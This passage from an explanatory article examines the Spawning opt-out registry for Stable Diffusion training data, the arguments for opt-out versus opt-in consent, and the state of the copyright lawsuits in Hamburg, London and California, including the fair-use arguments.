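In principle, a researcher with access to the opt-out registry could have checked the removal for early versions of Stable Diffusion by counting how many registered images appeared in the training lists LAION had published. Nobody outside Stability has the equivalent list for Stable Diffusion 3.

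Testing the model doesn't settle the question either. Failure to reproduce the illustrator's watercolour proves nothing, because even version 1.4 almost never reproduced a picture that appeared only once or twice in its training data. If the model imitates her style convincingly, it may have been trained on copies at addresses she never registered. Stability probably did remove the registered addresses, but the only public evidence is Spawning's statement that it did.

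### Old models and new styles

An opt-out registry could not recall versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, which were already on thousands of computers by March 2023. Karla Ortiz told MIT Technology Review that Stability should destroy its database and every model trained on artists' work, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Stability could delete its own copies, but not those other people had downloaded.

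Synthetic data may be another way around an opt-out. If Stability trained a new model on pictures generated by an older one, the new model could learn a registered artist's style without using any files from her web address. Stability hasn't disclosed enough about its synthetic data to show whether this happened.

Fine-tuning is a more direct route. In autumn 2022 a Reddit user trained Stable Diffusion further on 32 illustrations by Hollie Mengert, an illustrator in Los Angeles, and published the resulting model under her name, all without asking her. Baio, who reported the story that November, called it "Invasive Diffusion". Even if Stability had excluded all of Mengert's pictures from the original training, the Reddit user could still have collected the same 32 files and fine-tuned the model on them.

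Opt-In Art, a 2024 experiment by Hui Ren and colleagues, tested how little art an image generator needs. The researchers trained one on photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and similar work as far as they could. They then adapted it to an artist's style with a handful of examples. In user studies and automatic tests, it imitated styles about as well as models trained on large amounts of art.

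Removing an opted-out artist's work from the base model, and even removing everyone else's, gives her little protection against someone who wants to copy her in particular. It still matters for casual imitation, because most people type a name into a finished model and never fine-tune anything.

The same result undermines a common argument against asking permission. If a company can build a capable model from photographs and add styles from a few willing artists, it doesn't need every painting on the web. It would still need the photographs, and photographers have rights too.

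### The case for each default

Spawning acknowledged that its system had limits. Dryhurst told VentureBeat that "technically anyone could scrape the web", but he expected most people to use a few models from large organisations, which had little reason to refuse a ready-made opt-out list. Artists could use a voluntary registry while they waited for laws or industry standards.

Spawning also worried that if Google, Meta and every other developer set up a separate opt-out form, owners would have to fill in all of them, and that the web would become less open if site owners blocked crawlers instead. Its *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* cited research showing that robots.txt files had restricted over a quarter of the text from the most important sources in AI training data within a year. Spawning feared that such restrictions would hurt small developers and public models most.

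These are good arguments for one shared registry over many separate ones, but much weaker arguments for treating silence as permission. Ortiz objected that under an opt-out "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". The figures support her objection, because an artist who had never heard of Spawning was counted the same as one who was happy to take part.

Ed Newton-Rex, who ran Stability's audio team, argues for opt-in. He resigned in November 2023 because the company defended training on copyrighted work without permission as fair use. He then founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose developers have licensed their data. Newton-Rex says that opt-outs can't reach copies of a work that other people have posted, and that most creators never learn they can opt out. Both problems appeared in Spawning's first round.

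The main objection to opt-in is cost. Kapoor and Narayanan, who did not favour the opt-out either, thought the cost of licensing art for these models would probably be "astronomical in comparison" with their $25 million. That would favour rich companies and large agencies over small developers and individual artists. But the expense does not justify assuming that artists consent, and Opt-In Art suggests that a developer may need to ask far fewer artists than the size of LAION-5B implies.

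The UK government ran into the same difficulty when it proposed an opt-out system and considered a "do not train" registry as one way to run it. It later shelved the proposal. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons said respondents to the consultation thought opting out across many platforms and copies would be "impossible at scale", particularly for individuals and small firms.

Stability's plans have moved some way towards opt-in. Under a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, it said it was developing a marketplace where artists could choose to license work for training and be paid, according to Music AI's *Stability AI Pitches Artist Payouts as Lawsuits Mount*. But Stability AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 30 September, lets only customers opt out, by keeping their own prompts and generated images out of training. It offers no such setting for artists whose work Stability gathers from the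 web.

### The registry today

In May 2023, Spawning tried to make its system a standard by proposing ai.txt, a file in which a website could state its wishes about AI training. Developers would read the file when they downloaded the data. Few sites adopted it. IPTC's */ai.txt* survey of 502 news publishers found the file on four. Spawning also released PD12M, a dataset of about 12 million public-domain images, which developers can use without needing an opt-out.

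As of April 2026, the *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* entry in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects described the registry's public site as "currently under maintenance". The entry dated the latest update to September 2025, when a face search was added to Have I Been Trained. The catalogue's *Spawning Data Diligence* entry still listed the developer software as live, but its latest release dated from October 2024. Developers may still be able to check a list of addresses against the registry, but an artist who finds her work in LAION-5B appears to have no working page for adding it.

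## What courts have decided about the training

Whether a developer has to respect an entry in a registry such as Spawning's depends on copyright law, which differs between countries. The lawsuits over Stable Diffusion raise three questions: whether LAION and the trainers infringed copyright by copying pictures, whether the model itself is a copy, and whether the images it generates infringe. As of early December 2026, no court was known to have decided whether training Stable Diffusion was lawful.

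| Case | Point in dispute | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kneschke v LAION (Hamburg) | copying a photograph to build the dataset | ruling for LAION; further appeal allowed |
| Getty v Stability (London) | copying for training | withdrawn, no ruling |
| Getty v Stability (London) | whether the model is an "infringing copy" | ruling for Stability; Getty has appealed |
| Getty v Stability (London) | copyright in the outputs | withdrawn, no ruling |
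| Getty v Stability (London) | watermarks in the outputs | ruling for Getty on a few examples |
| Andersen v Stability (California) | training, model and outputs | allegations; main hearing in September 2027 |
| EVOX v Stability (California) | training and outputs | allegations; motions to dismiss pending |

### Copying a photograph to build the dataset

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found one of his pictures in LAION's dataset and sued the organization in Hamburg in 2023. LAION's software had downloaded the picture from an agency's website in 2021 to check whether the image matched its description. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, banned automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

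LAION relied on two text and data mining exceptions in a 2019 EU directive. Both let people copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them automatically, for instance to find patterns. Article 3 covers scientific research by non-commercial bodies, and copyright owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right. Under the German version of Article 4, a reservation for a work available online counts only if it is machine-readable.

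The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION on 27 September 2024 under the research exception. It held that compiling a free dataset was research even if the discoveries would come later. German law denies this exception to a research body if a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results, and the court found that Kneschke had not proved this. That test is hard to meet when the dataset is open to everyone. No other ruling has come as close to addressing Baio's charge of data laundering.

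On 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and held that both exceptions applied. To apply the general exception, it had to decide whether the agency's terms were machine-readable. The lower court had suggested, without deciding the point, that terms in ordinary prose might qualify because AI can now read them. The appeal court looked instead at the technology of 2021 and found that Kneschke had not shown that software could then detect such terms and act on them. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, but searches up to December 2026 found no decision there.

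The Hamburg rulings concern only the copy that LAION made to build its dataset. Stable Diffusion's trainers made their own copies later, and a company that trains a commercial model would normally have to rely on the general exception. The EU's Court of Justice is considering whether that exception covers the training of generative models, among other questions, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) reports that this is the first generative AI case to reach the court and that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on it in November 2026.

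### What this means for an opt-out registry

An entry in the Do Not Train Registry fits the Hamburg test much better than a sentence in a website's terms, because a developer's software can look up an address without interpreting prose. But no court is known to have decided whether a refusal in a third party's registry counts as a reservation, and the Hamburg judges did not require anyone to check such a registry. A developer could argue that it only has to check the place where it finds the work, such as the site's robots.txt file.

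LAION-5B and version 1 both predate Spawning, so nobody could have used its registry to reserve rights against either. Owners also could not use it to keep their work out of a future research dataset, because the research exception has no opt-out. At most, a registry could bind commercial developers who copied a picture after its owner had registered it.

It is also unclear whether registering one copy of a work would reserve the others. The directive lets owners reserve the use of a work, but a registry entry covers a file at one address. If the illustrator registers the copy of the lighthouse watercolour on her own site, a court might treat the painting as reserved everywhere, including the copy a fan pinned on Pinterest. The appeal court's focus on what software could detect suggests that she would have to register the Pinterest copy as well.

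The EU's AI Act gives registries some further support. Since August 2025, it has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations of rights. The Act doesn't mention Spawning's registry, and regulators enforce this requirement, so an artist would still have to bring her own copyright claim if a developer ignored her entry.

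### Why the English court did not rule on training

Getty's claim in London was far larger than Kneschke's. In January 2023 it sent Stability a letter alleging that 12 million links to Getty's content had been used in training, and it later sued for infringement of copyright, database rights and trade marks. The case went to trial in June 2025. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that any training had happened in the United Kingdom. UK copyright law covers copying done in the UK, and the developers had trained the model on Amazon's machines in other countries.

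Getty also dropped its claim that Stable Diffusion's outputs infringed copyright, because Stability had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples. The block gave Getty most of what it had wanted from this part of the case. A commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, lists other obstacles Getty would have faced, such as proving that ordinary users would get infringing pictures without contrived prompts.

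Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore decided neither point. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she later had wording added to her order to make clear that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright case and that the court had not ruled on it. The judgment makes no finding on whether AI training is lawful, although it is sometimes read as approval.

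The High Court did not find how many of Getty's pictures the trainers had used. Stability admitted, for the purposes of the case, that LAION-2B-en contained about 12.3 million items from Getty's collection, or about one in every 190 of its English pairs. It also admitted that the trainers had used at least some of Getty's copyright works. Getty wanted the judge to find that each main version had been trained on millions of them. She refused because the filters might have removed many of the pictures before training, and because she would have had to establish who owned the copyright in each one.

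### Whether the model is an "infringing copy"

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. Under UK law, people can infringe copyright by importing or distributing an "article" that they have reason to believe is an infringing copy. An article made abroad is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights had involved copying Getty's photographs, even if the weights contained none of them.

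Stability replied that an "article" had to be a physical object. The judge disagreed. She noted that people now store files in the cloud, and held that the 1988 law should also protect owners against electronic copies stored there.

Stability won on its other argument, that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy. Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case had treated the chip as an infringing copy only while it held the data. Smith reasoned that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's pictures, even briefly. Exposure to those pictures had changed the weights, but she considered the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

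This ruling rests on facts that Getty had conceded. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its works, and the judge saw no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. The owner of an image that researchers extracted from version 1.4 might have a stronger case. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts could produce the lyrics almost word for word. The Munich court had evidence of memorised works, which the London court did not, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to.

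### Getty's appeal

On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she thought had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software generally (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, published the week of the hearing. Searches up to early December found no judgment.

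The two sides disagree about what counts as an infringing copy. Getty argues that an article can qualify because of how it was made, even if it never held a copy of the work. Otherwise, it warned at trial, a company could do its copying abroad and bring the results into the UK. Stability replies that "infringing copy" includes the word "copy", which the same Act defines as a reproduction of the work. Getty's concern about evasion is serious, because the case shows how easily a developer can train beyond the reach of UK law. But Stability's reading fits the Act's wording better, and Parliament could close the gap.

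Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that if Getty won on this point, the court would still have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that a finding against Stability might apply only to models that people download, because users of the web version never receive the weights. The trial judge had already ruled out secondary infringement through DreamStudio for that reason.

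She also made findings of fact in case she was wrong about the law, and most of them favour Getty. People in the UK had downloaded versions 2 and XL many times, perhaps millions, and this counted as importing them. Stability knew that the training data came from the web without the owners' consent. In a staff chat from 7 June 2022, eleven weeks before the public release, participants including Mostaque discussed removing watermarked pictures and whether they could train only on public-domain data. They expected people to complain that Stability had used their work without paying. One of them wrote that "there is going to be a ton of noise over it" whether or not the training turned out to be legal.

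### Watermarks in the outputs

Getty had some success on trade marks. Versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion sometimes generated pictures with a distorted Getty Images or iStock watermark, which they had learned from agency previews in the training data. From two example pictures, the judge found that version 1 had infringed the iStock marks when people used it through Stability's own services. She also found that version 2 had infringed the Getty Images marks, based on one picture of a Japanese temple garden.

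The judge called these findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". There was no evidence that any UK user had generated either watermark with Stable Diffusion XL or version 1.6, and she could not tell how often users had done so with the older versions. She also rejected Getty's claim of harm to the reputation of its marks. The findings concern brand names in the outputs and would not help an illustrator who doesn't sell under a registered trade mark.

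Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where it can raise the training claim it dropped in London. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) notes that Stability says the model was trained in the United States.

### The artists' lawsuit in California

Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed the first class action over AI image generators in January 2023. They sued Stability, DeviantArt and the image company Midjourney. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims. He dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because neither artist had registered their works with the US Copyright Office. The artists then filed a new complaint with seven more plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, and added Runway as a defendant.

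They allege that the companies infringed their copyrights by copying their pictures for training, that the model itself infringes because it contains those pictures in compressed form, and that Stability encourages infringement by distributing the model.

On 12 August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed. At this stage of a US case, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The artists had cited research in which Stable Diffusion reproduced training images, and Mostaque's remark that Stability had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick found it plausible that the model contained protected works, even if only as mathematical representations, and that its makers had built it to facilitate infringement. He dismissed claims that the companies had unlawfully removed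 copyright information from images.

Mostaque's remark helped the artists get past this stage, but it is poor evidence of how the model works. The extraction experiment recovered very few images, not "any of them". To show that the model contains their own paintings, the artists will probably need examples of those paintings in its outputs. Without such examples, their claim about the copies made for training is safer, because it doesn't depend on what the weights contain.

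PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 Judge Orrick granted the artists more time, over Stability's opposition, and moved the next major hearing to 29 September 2027. At that hearing, he will consider whether the artists can represent a wider class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has set no trial date. The copyright claims against all four companies continue, as do the trade mark claims against Midjourney.

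### The EVOX lawsuit

In July 2026 EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, filed a similar suit in California against Stability, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face. EVOX alleges that the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion included about 104,000 of its licensed photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises the motions that three of the companies filed on 12 October. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027 and has not yet ruled.

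Stability argues that EVOX sued too late. US copyright claims have a three-year time limit, and Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022, three years and nine months before the complaint. EVOX could reply that the three years start only when an owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have. But since the autumn of 2022, anyone could have searched LAION's open dataset for their pictures, which may weaken that argument for owners. If Stability wins on this point, artists who haven't yet sued over the early versions may also be too late, unless the pending class action has paused the time limit for them.

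On the outputs, Stability argues that EVOX is trying to protect a "look" of white backgrounds, camera height and lighting, which copyright doesn't cover. The same argument would work just as well against a claim over Rutkowski's style. Stability also argues that users, not the company, generate the pictures. Runway and DeviantArt say they did not train the model.

### The arguments over fair use

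Stability's broadest defence against EVOX is that training a general-purpose image model is fair use. US judges decide this by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the original's market. The second and third seem to favour the artists, since pictures are creative works and the trainers copied them whole. But courts have often excused complete copying when the purpose required it.

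Developers argue that training is transformative, meaning that it uses a work for a new purpose. The trainers copied photographs to extract patterns from them, and did not show the photographs to anyone. US courts accepted similar reasoning when Google copied entire books to make them searchable. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train language models was fair use, although the Anthropic ruling did not excuse the company's library of pirated books. Neither decision binds the judges in the Stable Diffusion cases.

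The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued the opposing case in an October brief in the litigation against OpenAI. It argues that training isn't transformative, and that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation undermines the rulings developers rely on. In that case the court held that a magazine illustration Warhol had based on a photograph served much the same purpose as the photograph. The same objection could apply to an image generator that supplies stock pictures.

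The brief also argues that a market for training licences exists and that developers harm it when they don't pay. In 2023 Getty launched an image generator trained on its licensed library, which offers some support for this. But the argument is partly circular, because a developer owes a licence fee only if the use requires a licence. Both California judges refused to count these lost fees as harm.

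Artists may have a better argument that the outputs compete with their work. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta, thought that flooding a market with AI-generated works could often defeat a fair use defense, but the plaintiffs in that case had offered little evidence of it. Judge William Alsup, who ruled on Anthropic's training, rejected the argument. Artists may find the harm easier to prove than novelists, because users asked for imitations of artists such as Rutkowski by name. They would still have to show that they lost sales or commissions as a result. Andersen and EVOX also both allege that the model's outputs infringe, a claim that was not made in the Anthropic case.

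In the EVOX case, Stability has asked the court to accept its fair use defense before either side has gathered evidence. Judges rarely accept the defense that early, because the effect on the market is a question of fact. The artists' case is further along, and Orrick could rule on fair use after the hearing in September 2027, five years after Stable Diffusion's release.
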